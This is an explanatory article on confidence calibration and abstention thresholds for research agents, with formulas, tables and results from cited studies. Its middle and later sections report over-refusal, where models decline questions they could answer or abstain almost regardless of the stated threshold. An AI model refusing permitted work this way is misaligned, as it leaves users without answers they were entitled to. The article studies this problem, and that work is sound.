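A language model writes in tokens (words or parts of words) and assigns each one a probability. If the model's provider reveals these probabilities, averaging them over a run gives a confidence signal with almost no extra computation. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* averages the probabilities of all the tokens the agent wrote, except those in the final submission step.

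Token probability measures how predictable the wording was. A long run contains many routine phrases, so its average token probability can be high even when the agent guessed a key date. Correct but unusual wording lowers the average.

*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) compared token probabilities with stated confidence in agents that call tools by writing code. SimpleQA contains short factual questions, and HLE contains very hard expert questions.

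| Signal | SimpleQA, calibration error | SimpleQA, AUROC | HLE, calibration error | HLE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.121 | 0.655 | 0.656 | 0.614 |
| Token probability, last step | 0.101 | 0.699 | 0.686 | 0.604 |
| Token probability, whole run | 0.110 | 0.692 | 0.685 | 0.551 |
| Model trained on 48 features of the run | 0.068 | 0.752 | 0.031 | 0.644 |

The trained model in the last row uses features such as how token probabilities change between steps, and it has the advantage of labelled runs, which the raw signals lack. With temperature scaling, the last-step signal reaches 0.071 on SimpleQA, almost as good as the trained model. The trained model's 0.031 on HLE is less impressive than it looks, because its AUROC of 0.644 means it still often ranks failures above successes. It may have learned mainly that the agent usually fails on HLE.

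P(True) is the probability a model gives to its own answer being correct. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) computes it by showing the model its answer in a fresh chat, asking whether it is correct, and reading the probabilities of the two option letters. Averaging over both orders of the options cancels any preference for one letter. This needs only two short extra calls. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a version that takes more computation, with 20 sampled answers per question and five rounds of evaluation. They considered this too expensive for commercial models, so they asked those models for their two most likely answers with probabilities.

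Moon points out that P(True) is a probability of being correct only after someone recalibrates it on labelled answers. That recalibration may not carry over to new questions. Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, another set of factual questions, where at a threshold of 0.75 it scored below a prompt that simply offered "I abstain" as a reply. P(True) also reflects the model's mistakes, since a model that learned a false date will probably give that date a high score.

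### Asking the same question ten times

A designer can sample several answers from a model and check whether they agree, instead of asking the model to assess itself. The sampling needs some randomness, because a model that always picks the most likely next token will usually give the same answer each time.

Suppose an agent has to say when the 2022 Winter Olympics ended and states 90% confidence in its answer, 20 February. The designer samples ten answers and has a model group them by meaning, so that "February 20" and "the 20th of February" count as one answer:

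| Meaning | Answers | Share *p* | −*p* ln *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 February | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| 13 March, when the Winter Paralympics ended | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| 22 February | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The semantic entropy is the sum of the last column, 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and 2.30 (ln 10) if each meant something different. Without grouping by meaning, ten different wordings of the correct date would also score 2.30.

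Entropy isn't a probability, and it can be converted into a confidence score in more than one way. Dividing it by the maximum entropy for three distinct answers and subtracting the result from 1 gives 0.18, while using the maximum for ten samples gives 0.61. The share of the most common answer, 0.6, is easier to interpret. With a threshold of 75%, the agent would answer if it used its stated confidence of 90% but decline if it used the 60% agreement among its samples.

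The answer is right, but that doesn't show that 90% was the better estimate. If the 60% estimate is well calibrated, six in ten such answers will be right, and this may be one of them. To choose between the signals, we need to compare them on a set of labelled questions.

*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tested such signals with 16 samples per question. Agreement among the samples generally gave better Brier scores than stated confidence, though no method was best in every setting.

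Sampling is weakest when a model is consistently wrong, since ten identical errors have zero entropy. This is a particular risk for research agents because, if the designer resamples only the final answer, all ten samples depend on the same fetched pages and can repeat the same error. Rerunning the whole search ten times would also test the choice of sources, at about ten times the cost, but the searches may still all find the same popular page.

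Comparing answers from different models can expose errors that one model repeats but the others don't make. Each added model has to produce at least one answer. But models can share false beliefs, as a judging model can with the model it checks, and a weaker model may disagree simply because it is wrong. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* provides only modest evidence for comparing models. On TriviaQA, LMvsLM, a method in which one model cross-examines another, had an AUROC of 0.592, compared with 0.532 for the basic method. The result comes from one small Llama model, so we can't tell from it how well a panel of strong models would do.

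### Whether the documents contain an answer

A research agent can also estimate its uncertainty from the text it retrieved, a signal that a model answering from memory lacks. Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite, plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient for answering which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The context becomes sufficient if it also includes the fact that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

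Before the agent writes anything, a judging model can check whether the documents contain enough information to answer the question. The judge doesn't need the correct answer to do this. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. This check costs more than asking the agent for a confidence score because the judge has to read all the documents. FLAMe, a cheaper model, read the documents in pieces and labeled the whole context sufficient if any single piece was. This method can miss answers that depend on facts in two different pieces.

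Context can be sufficient to answer a question and still be wrong. The CBS News story about fabricated references is sufficient to answer how many papers had them, but its opening figure is wrong. If the agent has also fetched a page with a different number, the judge should rate the context insufficient unless something in it resolves the contradiction. Fetching a second source therefore makes the sufficiency signal more useful.

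Models can still answer correctly when the context is insufficient. The larger models in the study got 35–62% of such questions right, partly from memory and partly by guessing on yes/no questions. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence in a logistic formula that predicts errors. This raised the accuracy of Gemma 27B, a mid-sized open model, by over 10% on HotpotQA, whose questions often require several facts, when the model answered only the questions with the lowest predicted risk of error. It didn't help Gemma on Musique, a harder set of questions.

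A research agent under a strict citation rule has less reason to keep answers that the model remembered or guessed correctly, because it couldn't cite a source for them. So insufficient context is a good reason for the agent to search again, even when the model is confident.

### How documents change confidence

Zhou and colleagues sorted questions by whether the model knew the answer and whether the documents contained it. To establish what the model knew, they had it answer repeatedly without documents and graded each question as highly known, maybe known, weakly known or unknown. They counted the top two grades as questions the model should answer. They then supplied documents and measured how well agreement among samples predicted correctness. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better, for small models tested in English and Chinese:

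| Documents supplied | Llama, English | Qwen, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.250 |
| 10 irrelevant | 0.192 | 0.261 |
| 1 relevant, 9 irrelevant | 0.026 | 0.078 |
| 1 relevant, 19 irrelevant | 0.028 | 0.075 |

One relevant document greatly improved the scores, and adding ten irrelevant ones hardly changed them. Some of the improvement arose because the models were right more often, which makes high confidence safe. But Qwen was right 86.3% of the time with one relevant document among ten, and always stating 86% confidence would give a Brier score of about 0.118. Qwen's actual score was lower (better), at 0.078, so agreement also helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

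With only irrelevant documents, the models were overconfident when they answered and also refused questions they could have answered, which Zhou and colleagues call over-refusal. Qwen refused none of the questions it should have answered when it had no documents, but 35.5% of them when it had ten irrelevant ones. The published rates imply that in that condition it also refused about 37% of the questions it didn't know, so whether it refused was almost unrelated to whether it knew the answer.

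Training a model to refuse can make over-refusal worse. One method, which teaches a model to say "I don't know" to questions it got wrong, raised the over-refusal rate to 67.8%. Including irrelevant documents in the training examples lowered it to 27.0%.

Zhou and colleagues also measured the model's uncertainty with and without the documents. If the model is already fairly certain without them, it can ignore bad search results and answer from memory. On questions with only irrelevant documents, the untrained model's over-refusal rate was 28.2% with this method and 77.0% with a single uncertainty threshold. A research agent could use the same comparison to detect a failed search, though it would still have to label the answer as coming from memory. Sampling with and without documents roughly doubles the number of calls.

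Joren and colleagues found that models refused less often when given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 100% to 18.6%. These results are compatible with those of Zhou and colleagues, who deliberately supplied only irrelevant text, whereas Joren and colleagues used ordinary search results and prepared sources, many of which contained the answer. Gemini's 100% also suggests that the prompt without documents strongly encouraged refusal. Adding documents may therefore raise or lower refusals.

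### Evidence from agents and from long reports

Searching can make an agent more confident in its mistakes. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng et al., 2026) compared three versions of a small Qwen model: one answering from memory, one given a search tool, and one trained to use that tool. On HotpotQA questions that all three got wrong, their average confidence was 86%, 91% and 97% respectively. On mathematics problems, a tool for running code lowered confidence in wrong answers.

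Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the tools, since running code can expose an error while search results are noisy. That is plausible, but the type of task could also explain the difference, because the search agents answered factual questions and the code agents solved mathematics problems.

All of these agents gave short answers that a grader could mark right or wrong. Measurements of calibration are much harder to find for long reports, which contain many claims, some of them judgments with no agreed answer.

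Yuan, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation*, built an agent that breaks a report into smaller questions and attaches confidence scores to the answers. On a set of search questions, its normalized calibration error was 0.34, slightly better than Claude 4 Sonnet's 0.36. For the finished reports, they measured quality and presented case studies. They did not report calibration error for these because the reports have no reference answers.

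One of their examples gives reason for caution. The agent was researching an investor's principles, and its confidence rose from 3 to 8 after it opened a document containing only a sentence that had already appeared in the search results. The page added no evidence, so the score seems to have risen just because the agent read it.

Existing measurements of uncertainty about single claims in long text don't cover reports by browsing agents. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) tested several uncertainty signals on biographies written by five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Checking whether other sampled texts supported a claim gave calibration errors of 0.10 to 0.15. Checking only that they didn't contradict it gave errors of 0.16 to 0.61, probably because a text that never mentions a claim can't contradict it. *Think Through Uncertainty*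 (2026) trains a model to give a probability for each claim as it reasons, so that it can leave out the doubtful ones.

The smoothing scores from Singha Roy and colleagues come from full research reports. They can be used to detect overconfident wording, but not to check whether claims stated with 90% confidence are true 90% of the time.

Confidence scores in reports will therefore probably have to be calibrated on the agent's own output. The method in the 200-answer example works for claims too. The designer samples claims from past reports, turns each into a question such as "When did the Games end?", and records how often the agent's answers agree or how confident it says it is. People then check whether each claim is true, using sources the agent didn't rely on. Using the result of a support check as the label would take less work, but claims that repeat a source's error would be labeled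 true, and the confidence scores would be calibrated on those wrong labels.

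## Choosing the threshold for abstention

Even when an agent's confidence scores are calibrated, whether 85% is high enough to answer depends on how much a wrong answer would hurt the user and how much the user would lose if the agent declined. A designer can put numbers on those outcomes and calculate the threshold t from them. Alternatively, the designer can choose an error rate that users will tolerate and use labelled questions to find a threshold that achieves it.

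### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a correct answer is worth *v* to the user, a wrong answer costs *L* and an abstention costs *c*, all in the same units. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct, giving it is worth *pv* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, while abstaining is worth −*c*. Answering is the better choice when

*pv* − (1 − *p*)*L* > −*c*

which rearranges to

*p* > (*L* − *c*) ÷ (*v* + *L*)

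With *v* = 1, *L* = 9 and *c* = 0, the threshold is 9 ÷ 10, or 0.9. If abstaining carries a penalty of 1, perhaps because the user has waited twenty minutes without getting an answer, the threshold drops to 8 ÷ 10, or 0.8. Giving an answer with an 85% chance of being correct is worth 0.85 − 0.15 × 9 = −0.5 on average, which is worse than abstaining with no penalty but better than abstaining with a penalty of 1.

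The threshold depends only on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, *L* − *c*, and how much better a right answer is than no answer, *v* + *c*. In the example, these gaps are 9 and 1 when *c* is 0, and 8 and 2 when *c* is 1. A designer who can't assign values to the outcomes can ask users how many right answers would make up for one wrong one, compared with getting no answers. If they say nine, the threshold is 0.9. Using these gaps also prevents counting the benefit the user misses twice. That benefit is already in *v*, so *c* should cover only further losses, such as the time wasted waiting.

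Exams and benchmarks often express the same rule as a penalty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for an error. Putting *v* = 1, *c* = 0 and *L* = t/(1 − t) into the formula gives a threshold of t. A penalty of 9 again corresponds to a threshold of 0.9. Awarding t points for abstaining and 0 for an error creates the same incentive.

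The preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) misprints one of its penalties for wrong answers. It lists 2 points for a confidence threshold of t = 0.75, but the formula, t/(1 − t), gives 3. A designer who copied the 2 would in effect set the threshold at two-thirds.

Kalai and colleagues also call it impractical to base penalties on real harm, because the harm depends on the question, the application and the users. That is a fair objection for a public benchmark, but someone building an agent for one group of users knows much more about all three. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym with a wrong capacity limit for an elevator, and few designers would have trouble ranking those errors by harm.

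C. K. Chow derived this rule for pattern-recognition systems in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). The usual modern statement, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), sets *v* = 0 and *L* = 1, so the system answers when its highest probability exceeds 1 − *c*. Work on selective prediction since Chow's paper mostly studies how low the error rate can go at a given coverage. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces that approach to a 2010 paper by El-Yaniv and Wiener.

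Chow's analysis also shows how many answers an agent must withhold to avoid one more error. If the probabilities are right, an answer exactly at the threshold t has a 1 − t chance of being wrong. Near a threshold of 0.5, the agent therefore withholds two answers, on average, for each error it avoids. Near 0.9 it withholds ten, nine of them correct, and near 0.99 it withholds a hundred. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes these diminishing returns in its restatement of Chow's result.

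The threshold is the minimum probability of being correct for each published answer, while selective risk is the average error rate over all of them. If an agent with a threshold of 0.9 publishes three answers with probabilities of 0.92, 0.97 and 0.99, its expected error rate is 4%, not 10%.

Choosing a threshold this way requires accurate probabilities. Agents usually overstate their confidence, so a threshold of 0.9 on the raw score would let through far more errors than the designer intended. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of data. For a research agent, the classes might be recent news and settled history, although each class would need its own labelled questions.

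### Setting the threshold from labelled answers

A designer can choose the threshold from test results instead of relying on the probabilities. The agent answers a set of test questions, and people mark the answers. The designer tries different thresholds on the confidence score and calculates coverage and selective risk at each one. Plotting the two against each other gives the risk–coverage curve. This method works with any score that ranks answers, even an uncalibrated one.

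Here is an invented example with 300 questions:

| Threshold | Answered | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk | Upper bound, one threshold tried | Upper bound, four tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 0 | 20% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 7.0% |
| 0.90 | 120 | 3 | 40% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 7.9% |
| 0.80 | 200 | 12 | 67% | 6.0% | 9.5% | 10.9% |
| None | 300 | 60 | 100% | 20.0% | 24.2% | 25.7% |

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes the central problem as keeping risk within a limit while answering as many questions as possible. If the limit is 10%, the curve alone suggests a threshold of 0.80. But the agent may have made only 12 errors in 200 answers by chance, so the designer needs an upper bound on the true error rate.

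The Clopper-Pearson bound is the highest error rate at which a result this good would occur 5% of the time. It is easiest to calculate when there are no errors. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of getting 59 correct answers out of 59 would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. So 59 answers without an error support an error rate below 5% at 95% confidence, and 299 support one below 1%. If one answer is wrong, it takes 93 answers to support an error rate below 5%.

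These numbers count answers, not questions. An agent that answers only a fifth of the questions needs 295 labelled questions to produce 59 answers.

Each extra threshold the designer tries is another chance for a bad one to pass by luck. The standard correction, a union bound, divides the allowed 5% chance of a false pass among the thresholds. With ten thresholds, the allowed chance for each is 0.5%, and supporting an error rate below 5% takes 104 error-free answers instead of 59. In the table, trying four thresholds raises the upper bound on the error rate at 0.80 to 10.9%, so the designer has to use 0.90, which cuts coverage from 67% to 40%. Doubling the number of labelled questions would bring 0.80 back within the limit if its observed error rate stayed at 6%.

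In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Geifman and El-Yaniv use binary search to find the threshold, which keeps the correction for testing multiple thresholds small. With 1,000 labelled examples, their procedure tests ten thresholds instead of up to a thousand. They also calculate the bound on the error rate numerically, because formulas such as Hoeffding's inequality give much looser bounds when error rates are small. Hoeffding's formula would need 600 error-free answers to support an error rate below 5%.

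The curve is also the right way to compare two abstention methods, since either can reduce its error rate by answering less. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) recommends comparing risk at matched coverage. A model trained to abstain gives a single point on the plot, so the tester adjusts the other method's threshold until the coverage matches. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports risk at 80% and 90% coverage and the area under the whole curve, where smaller is better.

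### A test on quotations from Islamic texts

Rushdi, Khan and Akengin applied this method to misquotations of the Qur'an and Hadiths (reports of the Prophet Muhammad's words and deeds) in *When the Model Shouldn't Cite*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. *IslamicEval 2025* (Mubarak, Malhas and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition that supplied the data. The organizers put 251 questions to six language models, and experts in Islamic studies marked the quotations in the answers as correct or incorrect.

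In the part of the competition that Rushdi and colleagues used, a system receives an incorrect quotation and must supply the genuine text or report that none exists. The text has to match exactly, apart from some default marks that the scoring ignores. The winning system scored 68.18%, while a system that always reported that no genuine text existed would have scored 67.52%.

None of the competing systems could abstain. Rushdi and colleagues added this option by combining seven sets of model outputs, some public and some from their own runs with models of different families. For each quotation, they measured how far the seven disagreed with the majority answer and abstained when disagreement was high. They chose the threshold with a 60/40 calibration split and a Clopper-Pearson bound that included the union correction.

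Abstaining on 14% of the quotations raised accuracy on the rest above the reference leaderboard score, and abstaining on 44% raised it to 94%. At the 44% rate, a user with 100 quotations would get about 53 right answers and 3 wrong ones, and would have to look up the other 44. The bound also certified thresholds near 44% abstention.

The improvement over the leaderboard is weaker evidence than the 94%, because Rushdi and colleagues' score and the leaderboard score come from different quotations. They tested on the competition's development set, since the labels for its test set aren't public, and they don't claim to have won a direct comparison.

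The development set is also small, at 50 annotated answers. The competition's published scores are consistent with a test set of 308 quotations from 104 answers, so 50 answers probably contain about 150 quotations. If 60% of those were used for calibration and the system answered 56% of them, the bound would be calculated from about 50 quotations. Three errors in 50 is a 6% error rate, but the upper bound on the error rate would be nearly 15%, even before the union correction. The guarantee is therefore probably much looser than the 6% error rate the system achieved.

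It's also possible that the seven outputs agreed most often on quotations with no genuine original, which made up about two-thirds of the test set. If so, the system would be better at recognizing invented verses than at correcting garbled ones. That would still be useful, but a designer should measure the two abilities separately before relying on either.

### Conformal methods and what they assume

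Conformal methods also set a threshold from labelled examples, but they use a new example's rank among them. Mohri and Hashimoto apply this to long answers in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024). Their method splits an answer into claims, scores each one and removes the least reliable until the rest meets a target error rate.

Suppose a designer has 99 labelled reports and wants 90% of future reports to contain no false claims. For each labelled report, the designer finds the lowest threshold that removes every false claim, then sorts the 99 thresholds from low to high and uses the 90th for new reports. If a new report resembles the old ones, the threshold it needs is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among the sorted thresholds. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being at or below the 90th, in which case the filter removes every false claim.

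This works with any confidence score, but if the score ranks claims badly, the threshold will be high and the filter will delete many true claims along with the false ones.

The 90% is an average over the sets of 99 reports the designer might have collected, so an unlucky set can give a threshold that does worse. The Clopper-Pearson method gives 95% confidence that the chosen threshold keeps the error rate below the limit, which is a stronger guarantee.

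Conformal methods also differ in what they control, as *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Some produce a set of answers that probably includes an acceptable one, which doesn't limit the error rate of any single answer. Others limit the share of false results among those selected. The exact wording of a guarantee matters because an agent that answers one question in ten, and gets every answer wrong, still satisfies a guarantee that at most 10% of all questions will receive a wrong answer.

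Both conformal methods and the Clopper-Pearson bound assume that future questions resemble the calibration set. Conformal methods need the old and new examples to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability does not depend on their order. This assumption can easily fail for a research agent, for example when users start asking about this week's news but the calibration questions were about history, when the vendor replaces the model, or when the search engine changes its ranking. None of these changes triggers a warning, so the designer has to keep labelling fresh samples and recalculate the threshold when the error rate changes.

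Even if the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average error rate. Suppose 90% of an agent's answers concern biography and have a 2% error rate, while the other 10% concern medicine and have a 32% error rate. The overall rate is 5%, and a medical user who relied on it would greatly underestimate the risk of error. The remedy is to set a separate threshold for medical questions, using medical examples.

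### One claim or the whole report

Even a low error rate per claim can make errors likely in a long report. If each claim has a 95% chance of being correct and a report makes 100 independent claims, the chance that all of them are correct is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. On average, five will be wrong. For 95% of such reports to contain no errors, each claim would need to be about 99.95% accurate. To support that figure at 95% confidence, an evaluator would need to check 5,841 claims and find no errors.

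Errors in real reports cluster, since one bad source can produce ten false sentences. For the same accuracy per claim, clustered errors leave more reports entirely correct than independent errors would. In the extreme case, 95% accuracy per claim would mean that 5% of reports were wrong throughout and the rest were entirely correct. A designer who cares about whole reports therefore has to check whole reports rather than rely on accuracy per claim.

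Clustering also weakens error bounds for claims. If 59 correct claims in the labelled sample come from one report, they may all rest on the same good source, so they are much weaker evidence of a low error rate than 59 correct claims from 59 reports.

Mohri and Hashimoto's guarantee applies to the whole output. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) explains that their framework counts an output as factual only if every claim in it is factual. That is a demanding standard for a long report, and the filter can meet it by deleting almost everything, since an empty report contains no false claims.

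Filtering claims one at a time can also leave gaps in an argument, because the agent may delete a premise and keep the conclusion. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* therefore requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as factual. If the claim record lists the premises of each inference, code can remove or flag any inference that has lost one.

For most research reports, a threshold for each claim is the better starting point, because readers usually take away particular facts rather than the whole text. The values of *c* and *L* can differ between claims. Leaving out a detail that the agent volunteered barely harms the reader, so *c* is close to 0 and the threshold is 0.9 in the earlier example. Leaving out the fact the user asked for has a higher *c*, which lowers the threshold to 0.8. A claim that supports the main conclusion needs a higher threshold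 than both of these if an error in it would also make the conclusion wrong, because that raises *L*.

A threshold for the whole report makes sense when any error would spoil it, as in a list of doses or a court filing. Such reports should be short, and a person should probably check every claim anyway.

### Whether high thresholds make agents useless

A common objection to abstention is that an agent with a strict threshold will decline most of what people ask it. Users can't do much with a very accurate agent that rarely answers, and they may switch to one that guesses. The Islamic study illustrates this concern, since its system reached 94% accuracy by leaving 44% of the quotations unanswered.

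The objection is sound when someone chose the threshold by considering only errors. A target such as "selective risk below 5%" ignores the cost of abstaining, so an agent can meet it by answering almost nothing. The cost formula includes that cost as *c*, so the objection can be addressed by estimating *c*. A higher *c* lowers the threshold. Once *c* reaches *L*, the threshold is zero and the agent should always give its best guess, which may be right for brainstorming.

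Results from Kalai and colleagues show how much difference *c* makes. They had four models answer SimpleQA, then added a simple safeguard. Each model answered twice and judged whether its two answers were consistent, and it abstained if they weren't. The published scores imply these results for two of the models, per 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 |
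| GPT-5 with safeguard | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with safeguard | 61 | 9 | 30 |

The safeguard lowered both models' accuracy. If a right answer earns 1 point (*v* = 1) and an error loses 9 (*L* = 9), GPT-5 with the safeguard makes 30 fewer errors, which saves 270 points, but gives 7 fewer right answers and abstains 37 more times. The safeguard is therefore useful unless each abstention loses more than about 7 points. For Gemini 3 Pro, the limit is about 5.6 points. If an error loses only 1 point, the limits drop to about 0.6 and 0.3, and even a mildly annoying abstention can make the safeguard a bad choice.

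A better confidence score can also raise coverage without allowing more errors. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered school science questions from the ARC-Challenge benchmark. At an error rate of 10%, the model could answer only 0.9% of the questions when its confidence score was average token likelihood, but 46.3% when the score came from checking its own answers. An agent that refuses nearly everything may therefore have a reasonable threshold but a poor confidence score. But on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the self-check was only modestly better than average likelihood, and another simple likelihood score did better than both.

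The penalty for abstaining, *c*, is hard to measure. The time a user spends finding the answer elsewhere is fairly easy to estimate, but the loss of users who grow tired of refusals builds up over many questions and doesn't show up in any single one. A vendor also has an interest in setting *c* high, because it loses customers over abstentions while users bear most of the harm from errors. For high-stakes uses, it would be better for the organization deploying the agent to set the penalties for errors and abstentions.

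Designers can also reduce *c* by changing what the agent does when it abstains. For example, the agent can list the pages it read and what they left unresolved, which saves the user part of the search. Because the user loses less when the agent abstains this way, it justifies a higher threshold than a bare refusal would.

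## Making the model obey the threshold

Once a designer has chosen a threshold, the agent's confidence in each answer has to be compared with it. The designer can state the threshold in the prompt and leave the comparison to the model, train the model to act on the threshold, or use code to make the comparison after the model answers.

### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who guesses a stranger's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while a student who leaves a blank has none. Guessing is the best policy however unsure the student is, so developers who tune models for such exams train them to guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined grade this way,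 with no credit for "I don't know".

Giving the model a search tool doesn't remove this incentive to guess. If the search finds nothing, guessing still has a higher expected score than admitting failure.

Asking the model to answer only if it knows may not help much either. When Kalai and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 this instruction and asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, it gave three different dates, all wrong. OpenAI still maintains in its post *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain.

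The proposed remedy is to state t and the matching penalty for errors in each question's instructions. Most earlier tests that penalized errors did not disclose the penalty, so each test favored whichever model happened to guess at the right rate for it. If the prompt states t, one model could in principle be the best at every threshold. Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviorally calibrated if it abstains whenever its chance of being correct is below the stated threshold. (One sentence in the preprint reverses this and has the model abstain when its chance is above the threshold.) An auditor can test for behavioral calibration by comparing the model's accuracy and error rates at several thresholds, without asking it for a probability.

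### Four frontier models

The 2026 version of the paper simplifies the instruction. It tells the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below, say, 75%, and that an abstention counts as 75% correct. Moon quotes the results for four frontier models on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. The table gives the average score per question when a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and an error loses 3 points at t = 0.75 or 9 points at t = 0.9:

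| Model | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

All four models abstained more when the threshold was higher, so the instruction had some effect. But a program that declined every question would have scored 0, higher than any of the four. Even Claude, which scored −1.01 at t = 0.9, got at least 11% of all the questions wrong, because each error subtracts only 9 points and every right answer would have raised the score. For Gemini, the minimum is about 17%. Newer models may do better.

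### One line against the threshold

Moon tested the same wording on small open models from four families, OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each family supplied three versions from successive stages of training, which makes twelve checkpoints. They answered 500 short factual questions, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, without a search tool. Some prompts contained only the scoring rule, while others added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." On average, the checkpoints abstained on these shares of the questions:

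| Prompt | No scoring rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At t = 0.75, the added line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should also have raised abstention, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the line and 5.5 points without it. With the line, the models abstained about as often under a lenient threshold as under a strict one, so an auditor who saw only the 91% might wrongly conclude that they were applying a strict threshold.

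Other wording changes also affected abstention more than the threshold did. At t = 0.75 and without the line, the model abstained 24% of the time when the prompt expressed the rule as points lost for errors, and 35% and 10% of the time under two paraphrases. When the prompt had no threshold but included a sentence allowing the model to say "I don't know", it abstained 55% of the time.

Abstention had almost no room to rise from 93%, but it didn't rise without the line either, when there was plenty of room. Moon also tried the line on four other open models that abstained on 38–66% of the questions, and the higher threshold added at most 3.4 points in those models.

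### Checking decisions for consistency

Abstention rates can hide contradictory decisions about individual questions, so Moon compared each checkpoint's decisions on the same question at different thresholds. A model that follows the rule, and whose beliefs don't change with the threshold, can't decline a question at 0.5 and answer it at 0.9. The first decision implies a chance of being right below 50%, and the second a chance above 90%. For example:

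| Question | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 | Consistent with the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Answers | Answers | Declines | Yes, if its confidence is between 75% and 90% |
| B | Declines | Declines | Declines | Yes, if its confidence is below 50% |
| C | Declines | Answers | Answers | No |

Without the added line, the checkpoints made inconsistent decisions like those for question C on 1.4% to 40.1% of the questions across five thresholds, with an average of 13.5%. Some of the inconsistency may be noise, and Moon concedes that stating a different threshold could change a model's beliefs.

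With the line, the inconsistent share was at most 7.6%, but a model that always abstains passes this test perfectly. The final version of OLMo 3 nearly did this, declining 483 of the 500 questions at t = 0.5. A designer therefore also has to check whether the agent withholds answers worth giving. With Moon's external threshold, described below, the models answered 46% of the questions at the same setting, averaged over the twelve checkpoints, and 71% of those answers were right.

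The models might have failed because they didn't know how likely they were to be right. To test this, Moon showed the model its own answer to a question, stated the probability that the answer was correct, such as 70%, and asked whether to give it or abstain. At 70%, the right choice is to give the answer when t = 0.5 and abstain when t = 0.9. The checkpoints averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly.

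They did better, at 0.182, when the prompt left out the question and answer and mentioned only "a quiz question". Seeing an answer may have led the models to rely on their own assessment of it. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave that assessment about as much weight as the stated probability. Two larger open models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, responded much more strongly to a supplied probability, but when they answered questions themselves, raising the threshold still hardly changed how often they abstained.

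### What larger models do

Kumaran and colleagues found that larger models responded much more clearly to the threshold. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. The prompt told the model to estimate its probability of being correct without writing it down, answer if that was above the threshold, and otherwise choose "5" to consult an oracle. The threshold ran from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and the threshold affected its decisions about as much as its own confidence did.

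They also showed that changing a model's confidence changes how often it abstains. In Gemma 3 27B, an open model, they found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished confident from unconfident answers, then added or subtracted it as the model ran. The model abstained 66.5% of the time at the strongest setting for low confidence and 7.0% at the strongest setting for high confidence. The extra confidence made the model answer more often but did not add knowledge, and the accuracy of its answers fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

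So the models used their confidence, but they didn't simply compare it with the stated number. Leaving aside a small adjustment for difficulty, Kumaran and colleagues' fitted model gives the threshold at which GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain:

threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

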